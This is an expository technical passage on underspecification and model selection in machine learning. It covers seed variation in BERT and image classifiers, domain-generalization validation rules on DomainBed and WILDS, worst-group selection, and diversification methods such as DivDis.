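McCoy and colleagues cite earlier studies with similar results on artificial tasks. In one, 50 networks trained to replace symbols in a sequence all scored above 99 per cent on familiar data, but from almost 0 to over 90 per cent on one set of unfamiliar data. The tasks' designers had deliberately left certain cases out of the training data. The BERT result suggests that ordinary training data, not designed to be ambiguous, can leave a model's behaviour on unfamiliar data just as undetermined.

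D'Amour and colleagues repeated this experiment with a larger version of BERT, which they pretrained five times, fine-tuning each version 20 times. This produced the 100 language-inference models whose stress-test rankings they compared. The rank correlation between accuracy on ordinary examples and accuracy on HANS was 0.07, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.27. Ordinary accuracy better predicted accuracy on some other stress tests, with correlations of about 0.4 for sentences with spelling mistakes. The pretraining seed affected results on most of the tests.

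The models also varied in how strongly they associated occupations with men or women. When the task was to work out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to, all 100 models were right between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent of the time. The researchers then measured how closely each model's preference for "he" or "she" followed the actual share of women in an occupation, although the sentences made the right answer clear without that information. This correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across models that differed only in their random seeds. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of system.

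### Whether the spread is only noise

Equally good models get slightly different scores by luck, especially on small test sets, and stress tests are often small. An obvious objection to all these experiments is therefore that the models are equally good and the stress tests are just noisier than ordinary tests.

A permutation test shows how much models' scores would vary by luck alone. For the 50 image classifiers, a tester can count how many got each picture wrong, then reassign those mistakes to models at random, one picture at a time. This keeps hard pictures hard while leaving only luck to separate the models. After many such shuffles, the p-value is the share in which the scores vary at least as much as in the real results. D'Amour and colleagues compared the actual spread with the spread from randomly assigned errors. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the p-values were 0.20 for ResNet-50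 and 0.47 for BiT, so luck could easily explain the differences. On ObjectNet, they were 0.002 for ResNet-50 and below 0.001 for BiT, so luck is a poor explanation for the differences there, even though they are small.

Some of the other results are too large to need such a test. ImageNet's standard test set has 50,000 pictures. With that many, chance alone would give the ResNet-50 scores for pixelated pictures a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points, but the actual standard deviation was 2.4 points. For the sentences with subject and object swapped, the standard deviation was 17 points, which chance alone would produce only if the test had about five sentences.

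The medical evidence is weaker. The test set for the fifth camera had 287 pictures, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary set. A comparison that allowed for this difference in size gave a p-value of 0.007, which is fairly strong evidence, although it comes from only ten models.

The researchers also trained ten copies of a system that identifies skin conditions and compared their accuracy on different skin types. They shuffled the skin types among the pictures to see whether random groups of the same sizes would show as much variation between copies. The p-values for the four skin types were 0.29, 0.54, 0.03 and 0.42. At least one of four p-values would be as low as 0.03 by chance about 11 per cent of the time. The researchers call these results exploratory, and they are not good evidence that the copies treated any skin type differently.

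Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, worked out how to separate luck from real differences in quality. Suppose that many runs of one procedure produce error rates with variance V on a test set of n examples, and that a share eᵢ of the runs get example i wrong. If a mistake on one example made a mistake on any other neither more nor less likely, V would be (1/n²)Σeᵢ(1 − eᵢ). A larger V means that some models are better than others on many examples at once. Jordan proves that

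n/(n − 1) × [V − (1/n²)Σeᵢ(1 − eᵢ)]

is an unbiased estimate of the variance of the true error rate L(f).

Jordan trained 60,000 copies of a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The copies' accuracy on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, close to the 0.145 that independent mistakes alone would produce. The estimated standard deviation of their true accuracy was only 0.033 points. When Jordan split the test set in half, the quarter of the copies that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. Retraining such a network many times to find the best-scoring copy would therefore be a waste of effort.

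Copies of the same model differed more when the test data came from another source. Among 1,000 copies of an ImageNet classifier, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet pictures, 0.071 on a second test set designed to match them, and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which comes from a different source. The formula has already removed sampling noise from these figures, so noise cannot explain the increase. The objection therefore holds only for the familiar data, where most of the spread between copies is noise. The real differences can still be small. On ImageNet-Sketch, the best of 50 copies would be about 0.6 points more accurate than the average one.

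Jordan found one clear exception, which is that models can differ a lot even on familiar data when fine-tuning is unstable. After fine-tuning on a small set of sentence pairs, the larger version of BERT had a standard deviation of 2.08 points in true accuracy across runs, compared with 0.21 for the smaller version. These models are not tied, so a developer can use ordinary held-out data to reject the bad runs.

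The 100 models from the BERT experiment also differ in their weights, and this difference does not depend on the size of a test set. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis in which Juneja and colleagues checked which models' weights could be joined by a path along which the loss stays low. This sorted the models into almost the same two groups as their results on HANS, with those that used grammar in one region of low loss and those that relied on shared words in another. We would not expect the groups to match if the differences on HANS were due to luck.

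### Larger language models

Developers rarely pretrain a large language model twice because each run is expensive. The largest models in these experiments, which use several pretraining runs, have about 400 million weights, far fewer than today's leading systems. Yang and Park say they do not know whether their result holds for much larger models.

There is some evidence that larger models become more alike. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that Pythia models with different seeds gave to the next word or part of a word. Early in training, while the models mostly reproduced word frequencies, their predictions grew more alike. The predictions diverged as the models began to use context, then slowly converged again. This later convergence was faster in larger models and hardly happened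 in the smallest.

Even late in training, the models agreed much less about nouns, verbs and adjectives than about words such as "the". For rare words, their predictions were further apart at the end of training than at the start. These comparisons between kinds of word used only text that resembled the training text, and the largest models had 410 million weights. If the trend continues, very large models would agree closely on common text and differ mainly on unusual inputs, so ordinary test scores would reveal little of the difference.

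In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five random seeds on each of 13 tasks. On the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the five models' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.07 percentage points, yet two of the models gave different answers for 4 per cent of the question pairs on average. The test data were in-distribution, so this shows that fine-tuned models with nearly equal scores still make different mistakes, but not how they would compare on data from outside the training distribution.

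A stronger image model can also be more consistent than a weaker one in some respects and less consistent in others. Two copies of BiT disagreed on 25 per cent of ObjectNet pictures, half as many as two copies of ResNet-50. But BiT's accuracy varied more between copies than ResNet-50's did, both on ObjectNet and on pictures with altered contrast, even though all the BiT copies had the same pretraining.

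A developer with only one pretrained model can still produce many candidates by fine-tuning it with different seeds. In the BERT experiment, the resulting models' accuracy on some sentences ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. In Yang and Park's experiment, changing the seed often made little difference. They fine-tuned seven of their pretrained models 14 times each. On the mixed questions, the two best scored at least 31 per cent every time, while the two worst never exceeded 10 per cent.

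## Choosing by performance on a held-out domain

Developers often have labelled data from several domains, such as several hospitals or wildlife cameras. They can withhold a whole domain from training and see which candidate does best on it. In experiments, this has often led to no better choice than testing on more data from the training domains, and sometimes to a much worse one, even though it seems closer to using the model at a new hospital. The candidates in most of these experiments differ in their hyperparameters, which are settings the developer fixes before training, such as how far the algorithm moves the weights at each step.

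### Four rules

Suppose a developer has labelled scans from hospitals A, B and C and wants a model for hospital T. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes three of the rules below: pooled validation, leave-one-domain-out validation and oracle selection.

In pooled in-distribution validation, the developer sets aside some scans from each of A, B and C, trains every candidate on the rest, and picks the one with the highest accuracy on all the set-aside scans together. This is the ordinary held-out test applied to a mixture of hospitals. The developer is assuming that scans from T resemble that mixture.

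For leave-one-domain-out validation, the developer takes one configuration of hyperparameters and trains three models with it. One learns from B and C and is tested on A, one learns from A and C and is tested on B, and one learns from A and B and is tested on C. With k training domains, the score of configuration c is

(1/k) Σ accuracy of M(c, all domains except d) on domain d,

where the sum runs over the k domains and M(c, …) is the model that c produces from the data named. The developer picks the configuration with the best score and trains a new model with it on all k domains. The assumption here is that A, B, C and T are all random draws from one population of hospitals, and that the aim is to do well on average over that population. Comparing 20 configurations on three hospitals takes 60 training runs, plus one for the final model. Because the developer throws away the models that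 earned the scores, this rule cannot choose between finished models that differ only in their seeds, as the 100 copies of BERT did.

A separate validation domain avoids that problem. The developer keeps a fourth hospital, D, out of training, then scores each candidate on it. The developer can use this to choose among models trained with different seeds or among checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. It works only if models that do better at D also do better at T, and it uses labelled data that could have gone into training.

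Oracle selection uses labelled scans from T itself, so the only assumption is that those scans are a fair sample. It cannot be used to measure how well a method performs on an unknown domain, because it requires labels from that domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report oracle results for comparison only, and they tested each of 20 configurations on the labelled target data once, at the end of training.

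### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared pooled validation, leave-one-domain-out validation and the oracle on DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets with three to six domains each. They used each domain in turn as the target and tried 20 random configurations of each of nine training methods on it. They repeated the study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in all.

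Eight of the methods were designed for new domains. The ninth was ordinary training, which minimizes the average error over all the training examples. Under the same selection rule, none of the other eight beat its average accuracy by more than a percentage point. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary training in the target domain, in per cent.

| Dataset | What differs between domains | Pooled | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
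|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | link between colour and label | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | angle of the digits | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| VLCS | source of the photographs | 77.4 | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| PACS | photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches | 85.7 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Office-Home | style of picture | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| Terra Incognita | camera location | 47.2 | 46.2 | 52.7 |
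| DomainNet | style of picture | 41.2 | 40.8 | 41.6 |
| Average | | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |

Leave-one-domain-out validation is 3.2 points behind pooled validation, but about four fifths of that deficit comes from Colored MNIST. Without it, the averages are 69.5 for pooled validation, 68.7 for leave-one-domain-out and 70.7 for the oracle. The remaining gap of 0.8 points is small, and half of it comes from PACS. Still, with Colored MNIST left out, all nine training methods did worse on average under leave-one-domain-out validation, by between 0.2 and 2.5 points. The methods shared the same six datasets, so their results aren't independent, but nothing in them supports withholding a domain.

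The oracle's advantage is also concentrated in a few places. On Terra Incognita, which uses pictures from the wildlife cameras studied by Beery and colleagues, it improved on pooled validation by 5.5 points. Accuracy rose from 50.8 to 59.9 per cent at one camera location, but only from 57.9 to 58.9 at another. The candidates therefore included better models for these locations, but neither of the rules that used only training domains selected them. On Office-Home the oracle did slightly worse than pooled validation, which can happen because the oracle had to take each model as it stood at the end of training.

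### Why the withheld digits mislead

Colored MNIST has three domains, in which colour agrees with the label in 90, 80 and 10 per cent of examples, while shape agrees with it in 75 per cent in every domain. The results for ordinary training depend heavily on which domain is the target.

| Target domain | Training domains | Pooled | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% and 10% | 72.7 | 46.0 | 72.3 |
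| 80% | 90% and 10% | 73.2 | 46.6 | 73.1 |
| 10% | 90% and 80% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |

In the last row, colour predicts the label better than shape in both training domains, so both rules favour it. Holding out one of these domains does not help, because the colour shortcut works in both.

In the other two rows, colour predicts opposite labels in the two training domains. If the developer trains on the 80 and 10 per cent domains together, colour agrees with the label in only 45 per cent of examples, which makes it nearly useless, so the model learns the shape. Pooled validation then gives close to the 75 per cent that shape allows. Leave-one-domain-out validation, however, trains on one of these domains at a time and tests on the other. A model trained only on the 80 per cent domain learns to follow colour and is right on 10 per cent of the withheld examples. A model trained only on the 10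 per cent domain learns the opposite colour rule and is right on 20 per cent. A configuration that learns its training data well therefore averages 15 per cent, while one that guesses averages 50. Choosing by this average favours configurations that barely learn, and the final accuracies of 46.0 and 46.6 per cent are about what guessing would give.

So scores on the withheld domain can be misleading even when the shortcut fails there. The developer needed to know how a configuration behaves when trained on both domains, but the scores came from models trained on only one.

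The oracle's 30 per cent in the last row is still worse than guessing, because no selection rule can find a good model if every candidate relies on colour. Invariant risk minimization, the training method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed along with this dataset, looks for features that a classifier should use in the same way in every training domain. This method did produce good candidates for the same target, but only the oracle, which uses labels from the target, found them. The oracle reached 65.2 per cent, compared with 10.1 for pooled validation and 10.0 for leave-one-domain-out.

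### A separate validation domain

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, got better results by validating on a domain found in neither the training data nor the test data. WILDS is a benchmark of ten datasets whose domains differ in ways that arise in practice. In one of them, Camelyon17, models learn to recognize tumour tissue in microscope images. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth the validation data and a fifth the test data. In another, iWildCam, models learn to identify animals in pictures from 243 cameras, and developers validate on 32 other cameras and test on 48 more.

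For six datasets, Koh and colleagues chose the hyperparameters and when to stop training once with in-distribution validation data and once with the separate domains. The table shows how well the ordinarily trained models then performed in the target domain, with the standard deviation between repeated runs in brackets.

| Dataset and measure | Chosen on in-distribution data | Chosen on separate domains |
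|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy (%) | 65.8 (4.9) | 70.3 (6.4) |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 29.8 (0.6) | 31.0 (1.3) |
| FMoW, accuracy in the worst region (%) | 31.9 (0.8) | 32.8 (0.5) |
| PovertyMap, correlation | 0.46 (0.06) | 0.46 (0.07) |
| Amazon, accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers (%) | 53.8 (0.8) | 53.8 (0.8) |
| Py150, accuracy (%) | 67.9 (0.1) | 67.9 (0.1) |

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each species, so rare species count as much as common ones. A species' F1 score combines the share of its pictures that the model finds with the share of the model's identifications of that species that are right. FMoW contains satellite images of buildings and land from five regions of the world.

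Choosing on the separate domains gave a better model on three datasets and an equally good one on the other three. The evidence for each gain is modest, because every gain is less than twice its standard error if we treat the runs as independent. Camelyon17 had ten runs, and the other two datasets with gains had three each. Choosing this way also lowered accuracy at Camelyon17's training hospitals from 98.7 to 93.2 per cent.

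Koh and colleagues expected some benefit because the separate validation set carries information that ordinary training ignores. Assembling the set required records of which hospital or camera each example came from, and some of the measures, such as accuracy for each region, use similar records. A developer who selects on this set therefore makes mild use of the domain labels even if the training method does not.

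This rule differs from leave-one-domain-out validation in two other ways. The developer scores the candidate models themselves, trained on all the training domains, so the problem with the split pair of digit domains cannot arise. The rule also uses extra labelled data, which makes the comparison with in-distribution validation slightly unequal. A developer with labelled data from a fourth hospital could train on it instead, and the table does not show whether that would help more. Training on labelled data from the target hospital did help. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0 to 82.9 per cent.

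Even on Camelyon17, performance on the validation hospital did not reliably predict performance on the test hospital. The hospitals stain tissue differently, and Koh and colleagues had picked the test hospital because its images looked the most distinctive. They compared ordinary training with three methods designed for new domains.

| Training method | Accuracy at the validation hospital | Accuracy at the test hospital |
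|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.9% | 70.3% |
| Group DRO | 85.5% | 68.4% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 86.2% | 64.2% |
| CORAL | 86.2% | 59.5% |

Group DRO gives more weight to the domains with the highest loss, and CORAL makes the statistics of a model's internal features similar across domains. The methods rank in the opposite order at the test hospital from their order at the validation hospital. The differences at the validation hospital (middle column) are small enough to be luck, but the 11-point gap between ordinary training and CORAL at the test hospital is not. A developer who chose by validation results would have picked CORAL and lost those 11 points. Copies of one model that differed only in their seeds also varied much more at the test hospital than at the validation hospital. Koh and colleagues conclude that some of their models do well everywhere, but that nobody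 can reliably pick them out using the training and validation data.

Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, raise the same objection about iWildCam. They compared the checkpoints with the best validation accuracy to those with the best validation F1 from the same training runs. The checkpoints chosen by accuracy were 2.5 points more accurate on the validation cameras (66.6 against 64.1 per cent) but 0.4 points less accurate on the test cameras (68.6 against 69.0). They find this unsurprising, because the validation cameras differ from the test cameras as much as the training cameras do.

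This is weak evidence for their claim that validation and test scores correlate weakly, because it comes from two ways of choosing checkpoints in three runs. Their description of the data makes the claim more plausible. The dataset covers 182 categories, but half of its cameras recorded fewer than five categories, so a score on 32 cameras depends a lot on which animals live nearby. On FMoW, by contrast, their improvements on the validation images carried over to the test images. When they reduced the number of images the algorithm processes at each step from 64 to 20, accuracy in the worst region rose by 2.2 points on the validation images and 3.0 on the test images.

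### More recent comparisons

DomainBed and WILDS left open whether a cleverer use of withheld domains could beat pooled validation. Zaveri (2026) tested one such selection rule in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*. Researchers usually adjust a selection rule after seeing how it does on some targets, so good results on those targets are weak evidence. To avoid this problem, Zaveri designed the rule on VLCS and Office-Home and finalized it before trying it on Terra Incognita and on SVIRO, a dataset with ten domains.

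Each target had the same 64 candidate configurations for every rule. Zaveri's rule first keeps the 16 with the highest pooled validation scores. Among these it picks the one with the highest value of

average accuracy on withheld domains − standard deviation of that accuracy between domains,

which favours configurations that do well on every withheld domain over those that do very well on some and badly on others.

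Over the 14 new targets, the rule averaged 0.10 percentage points better than pooled validation, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.69 to +0.96. It did better on five targets and worse on nine. The average is positive only because Zaveri weighted the two datasets equally; weighting each target equally would give a loss of 0.05 points. Results ranged from a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location to a loss of 4.3 on one SVIRO domain. All 14 chosen configurations scored better than the pooled choice on the withheld training domains, but the improvement did not carry over to most targets. Much of the variation was noise from training, since in 11 of the 14 cases the configuration that did better with one seed did worse with another.

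Zaveri measured how all 64 candidates performed on each target domain in VLCS and Office-Home, which shows how much any selection rule could have gained. The best candidate beat the median one by between 2.8 and 9.5 points. Pooled validation came within 0.9 points of the best candidate on average, and plain leave-one-domain-out validation came within 2.1. Pooled scores also predicted target accuracy closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.87.

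That correlation is a reason to be cautious about applying these results to tied models. Many of the 64 configurations were poor, and familiar data are enough to reject those. The 16 on the shortlist are closer to the situation in which a developer needs help, but even they were probably not tied. Zaveri's rule won five times and lost three when it picked a configuration that pooled validation had ranked between second and eighth, and it lost all six times when it picked one ranked ninth or lower. Zaveri noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it is only a hint that the lower half of the shortlist was already too weak.

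Zaveri offers several explanations for the lack of a gain but does not claim to have determined which are responsible. The training domains may not differ from one another in the ways that matter in the target domain. Leave-one-domain-out validation also trains each model on one domain fewer than the final model will use, the same problem that was so damaging on Colored MNIST. Finally, the highest of many noisy scores tends to be inflated by chance.

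Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, found a similar result for a different kind of unfamiliar data. Their networks had to name properties of an object, such as its shape and colour, in combinations that never occurred together in training. A network might see yellow apples and green bananas, then have to recognize a green apple. The researchers withheld one further combination for validation and tested whether the score on it or the in-distribution validation score was better for choosing a checkpoint from a network's training. Checkpoints chosen by in-distribution validation were on average 9.3 points less accurate on the test combinations than the best checkpoint of the same network, and those chosen on the withheld combination were 10.0 points less accurate.

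Both choices were far from the best, which matters more than the 0.7-point difference between them. On several of these datasets, most networks reached 99.9 or 100 per cent on in-distribution validation, so that score can hardly have separated the later checkpoints. A single withheld combination was no better as a guide, because some combinations are much harder than others and accuracy on an easy one does little to predict accuracy on the rest. ResNet-101, one of the larger image networks in the study, averaged 87 per cent on the withheld combinations of one dataset and 47 per cent on the test combinations.

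### Choosing by the worst-served group

Sometimes the training data already contain a few exceptions to the shortcut, such as cows on sand. A developer can then score those examples separately instead of finding a new domain. If the data fall into groups, the usual rule is to pick the model with the highest accuracy on its worst group.

The standard test case is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) made by pasting cut-out photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95 per cent of the waterbirds appear over water and 95 per cent of the landbirds over land. Bird and background define four groups, two of which are rare: waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. On data with these proportions, a classifier that used only the background would be right 95 per cent of the time but wrong about every bird in the two rare groups. A classifier that used only the bird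 and was right 90 per cent of the time in each group would have an average accuracy 5 points lower, but its worst-group accuracy would be 90 points higher.

The rule needs enough examples of the rare groups. In the Waterbirds validation set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, and the smallest group has 133 pictures. For a model with 90 per cent accuracy in that group, the standard error is 2.6 points, which is small enough to reject a model that classifies by background. Most developers who collect data in the ordinary way would have far fewer examples of the rare groups.

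Delzer and Bender (2026) recreated that situation in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They compared five ways of correcting models that rely on a shortcut. For most of their datasets, they allowed only 800 training and 200 validation examples, with 1 per cent of the examples in each of the smallest groups, which left two validation examples in each of those groups. They report that this scarcity made model selection and hyperparameter tuning unreliable.

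With two examples, a model's accuracy in the group can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. A model that is right about half of such cases has a one in four chance of getting both right, so out of 20 such models about five will have a perfect score. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time has a 19 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong and falling behind them. Averaging over the four groups, as Delzer and Bender did for some of their choices, reduces the problem, but one picture in a rare group still moves the average by 12.5 points.

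The developer must also know which group each validation example belongs to. Delzer and Bender note that labelling groups by hand is often infeasible, and the automatic tool they tried had difficulty with complex features and very uneven groups.

With larger groups, the rule is safe but may achieve little. Irie and colleagues compared choosing FMoW checkpoints by overall accuracy with choosing them by accuracy in the worst region, under four training set-ups. Choosing by the worst region raised its accuracy by 1.1 to 2.9 points on the validation images but only by 0.2 to 0.6 on the test images, which is within the variation between runs. Overall test accuracy fell by up to 1.3 points. Part of the validation gain may have been luck, and part may have disappeared because the test images were taken in later years, when the world had changed.

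Zaveri tried a related idea in an earlier experiment, scoring models half on their average over the withheld domains and half on the worst of them. Compared with pooled validation, choosing by this score lowered target accuracy by 0.1 points on PACS, which could easily be chance. On a set of product reviews, the loss was 0.3 points and appeared in nine of ten repetitions.

### When a withheld domain helps

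These results fit the two conditions explained earlier: the candidates must disagree on the withheld domain, and the one that does better there must also do better in the target. A developer who suspects a particular shortcut can choose a domain where it wouldn't work. For example, if a pneumonia model might be relying on the metal tokens in its X-rays, a hospital that uses no tokens or places them differently is a useful validation domain. The shortcut would still work at a hospital with the same tokens and a similar pneumonia rate, just as colour still worked as a shortcut in the two digit domains with similar colouring.

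Without such a suspicion, the developer has to treat the withheld domain as a random draw, so the number of domains matters more than the number of examples. Suppose model f is on average 2 points more accurate than model g across hospitals, but the gap varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the gaps follow a bell curve, g is the better model at 31 per cent of hospitals. A developer who validates at one hospital will therefore pick g 31 per cent of the time, however many scans that hospital provides. Averaging over nine hospitals reduces the standard deviation to 4/3 points and the risk of picking g to 7 per cent. Camelyon17 has nearly 35,000 validation images, but they all come from one hospital. In DomainBed, leave-one-domain-out scores average over only two to five domains.

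A developer who has three or four domains and doesn't suspect a particular shortcut therefore has little reason to prefer leave-one-domain-out validation to pooled validation, which takes less computation and has done at least as well. A separate validation domain is more useful when there are many domains to spare or when one of them is known to break the shortcut, and it also lets the developer compare finished models. Neither way of holding out a domain is a good substitute for labels from the target domain. On Terra Incognita, using target labels to choose among the same candidates raised accuracy by 5.5 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that anyone who really wanted to classify cartoons would find it easiest to collect and label a small set of them.

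## Finding and labelling the inputs on which candidates disagree

A few labels from the target setting help only if one of the candidates does well there. On Colored MNIST, even the candidate chosen by oracle selection did worse than guessing, because every ordinarily trained candidate relied on colour. Some methods therefore train candidates to differ, then use the labels on inputs where the candidates disagree.

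### Why new seeds may not produce a better candidate

Retraining BERT with new seeds gave models that differed widely on unfamiliar sentences. In other tasks, every training run produces a model that relies on the easiest feature. Teney and colleagues show this with collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In the training data, each picture indicates the label, so a model could rely on any of them. Ordinary training produced models that used a few pixels of the handwritten digit. Their accuracy was 99.8 per cent on test collages where only that digit matched the label, but about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, where only one of the other three pictures did.

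Lee and colleagues found the same problem on a version of Waterbirds without the two rare groups, so the background predicts the label perfectly. They trained two networks separately and used labelled target pictures to choose the better one, which got only 36 per cent right in its worst group. When they instead trained the two networks to differ from each other, the chosen one got 82 per cent right in its worst group.

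### Diversify and Disambiguate

Their method, Diversify and Disambiguate (DivDis), needs labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled inputs from the target setting. It trains all the candidates at once, as parts of a single network. The shared part turns a picture into a list of features, and each candidate is a separate final layer, called a head, that turns the features into an answer. Training minimizes

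Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(fᵢ),

where fᵢ is head i, the middle sum runs over pairs of different heads, and the developer sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂. The first term is the ordinary training loss on the labelled examples, which keeps every head accurate on familiar data. The other two terms use the unlabelled target inputs.

I is the mutual information between two heads, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

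I(fᵢ, fⱼ) = Σ p(a, b) ln[p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))].

Here p(a, b) is the share of target inputs on which head i answers a and head j answers b, p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each head separately, and the sum runs over all pairs of answers. Suppose each head labels half of the target pictures "cow". If the heads always agree, I is ln 2 (about 0.69). If their answers are unrelated, they agree on half of the pictures and I is 0. If they never agree, I is again 0.69, because each head's answer determines the other's. The loss therefore does not simply reward disagreement. A head that reversed the background classifier's answer on every target picture would always disagree with it but would still rely on the background.

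The last term, R, closes a loophole. A head that answers "cow" to every target picture reveals nothing about the other heads, so its mutual information with them is 0. R penalizes this by comparing the share of each answer, p(a), with an expected share q(a):

R(fᵢ) = Σ p(a) ln[p(a)/q(a)].

The expected share of each label can be taken from the training data. If half of those labels are "cow", a head that always predicts "cow" has a penalty of ln 2. On the modified Waterbirds dataset, leaving out this penalty lowered accuracy in the worst group from 82.4 to 77.5 per cent.

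To choose a head, DivDis adds up the differences between the heads' outputs on each unlabelled target input. The developer labels the inputs with the highest totals and keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues usually trained two heads and labelled 16 inputs. In a task with pictures that combine a digit and a vehicle, one label was enough to find the better head, compared with up to 32 labels when the inputs were chosen at random.

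The inputs on which the heads disagree most are not a random sample of all the disagreements, so the earlier bound on the risk of a wrong choice does not apply to this procedure. The winner's score on these inputs is also a poor guide to its overall accuracy. With two heads and two possible answers, exactly one head is right on each disagreement, so the winner gets at least half of the labelled inputs right even if both heads do badly elsewhere. A developer who wants to know the winner's accuracy also needs to label some randomly chosen inputs.

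### How well DivDis worked

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on six tasks after removing every training example that contradicted the shortcut. The table gives the percentage accuracy in the worst group. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, and MultiNLI is a language-inference task in which words such as "never" often signal a contradiction.

| Task | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
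|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| CelebA, mouth slightly open | lipstick | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| CelebA, attractive | smile | 41.1 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| CelebA, wavy hair | high cheekbones | 71.9 | 83.7 | 67.1 |
| CelebA, heavy make-up | big lips | 23.0 | 21.7 | 73.5 |
| MultiNLI | negation | 22.8 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

DivDis did best on five tasks but did worse than ordinary training on the wavy-hair task. Group DRO is a weak baseline here because the training data contained no examples of the rare groups for it to emphasize.

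A more useful comparison is with two methods that also used labels from the target setting. The first added labelled examples from the rare groups to the training data and trained the whole network. The second trained the network on the original data, then retrained its last layer on an equal number of labelled examples from each group. On Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis with 4 target labels did better than either method with 128.

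But DivDis also trained on a set of unlabelled target pictures, which neither competing method used. In the Waterbirds target pictures, bird and background are unrelated, so a head that relies on the bird and a head that relies on the background give unrelated answers, as the mutual-information term requires.

On Camelyon17, where the unlabelled images came from a hospital outside the training data, DivDis reached 90.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 86.7 for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images. The gain was smaller for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, where many patients with the condition already had a chest drain that a model could use as a shortcut. For patients without a drain, the probability that the model rated a diseased patient above a healthy one rose from 0.717 to 0.737. The researchers picked the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain,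 which a developer could do only after identifying the drain as a possible shortcut.

### When forcing candidates apart fails

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, 2023) varied the unlabelled data to see how much these methods depend on it. They compared DivDis with D-BAT, which trains models one after another and rewards each new one for disagreeing with the earlier ones. DivDis did best when the shortcut gave the right answer on half of the unlabelled inputs, and D-BAT did best when it gave the right answer on none of them. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy when the proportion moved away from its best value.

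The two loss functions explain this. If r is 0, every unlabelled cow stands on sand and every camel on grass, so the animal classifier and the background classifier never agree. Their mutual information is then at its maximum, so DivDis penalizes this pair, even though it is the one the developer wants. D-BAT rewards the pair, but when r is one half, its loss is lower for a head that reverses the background classifier's answers. As r approaches 1, the accuracy of both methods falls to chance, because the shortcut also works on the unlabelled inputs and they can't be used to tell it apart from the right feature. A developer usually can't calculate r without labels, so it is hard to know in advance which method suits the data.

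The choice of network mattered almost as much. Using the second-best combination of network design and pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, even though the researchers always picked each method's best head. Adding heads did not make up the loss. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, D-BAT scored 57.1 per cent in the worst group whether it trained two models or five, and DivDis stayed between 48 and 52 per cent. More heads did help on the collages, which have four features to find, where Lee and colleagues raised the best accuracy on the house number from 66.5 to 75.1 per cent by going from two heads to four.

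Benoit and colleagues also prove that variety alone does not guarantee a good candidate. Suppose the right answer is yes for both of two target inputs, and three heads answer "yes, no", "no, yes" and "no, no". Each pair of heads differs on at least half of the inputs, but no head is right more than half the time. More generally, for n inputs, 2n − 1 heads can all differ this much and still do no better than guessing, so choosing among them cannot help. When DivDis succeeds, it is partly because the network tends to learn features that suit the task.

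### Keeping models apart by their gradients

Teney and colleagues compare what the models respond to rather than their answers. A model's input gradient at a picture lists how much its output would change if each pixel changed slightly. For every pair of models and every training picture, they add cos²θ to the loss, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. This term is 0 when the gradients are perpendicular, in which case a small change to the picture along one model's gradient leaves the other model's output almost unchanged. For tiny random changes to the picture, the mutual information between the two outputs is −½ ln(1 − cos²θ), which is also 0 when the gradients are perpendicular.

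Two models could have perpendicular gradients and still give the same answer on every natural photograph. A picture with a thousand pixels has a thousand perpendicular directions, and most of them are changes that never occur in real pictures. On the collages, models trained with this condition alone each relied on one or a few pixels. Even with 1,024 such models, taking the best one for each of the four test sets gave an average accuracy of only 71.9 per cent.

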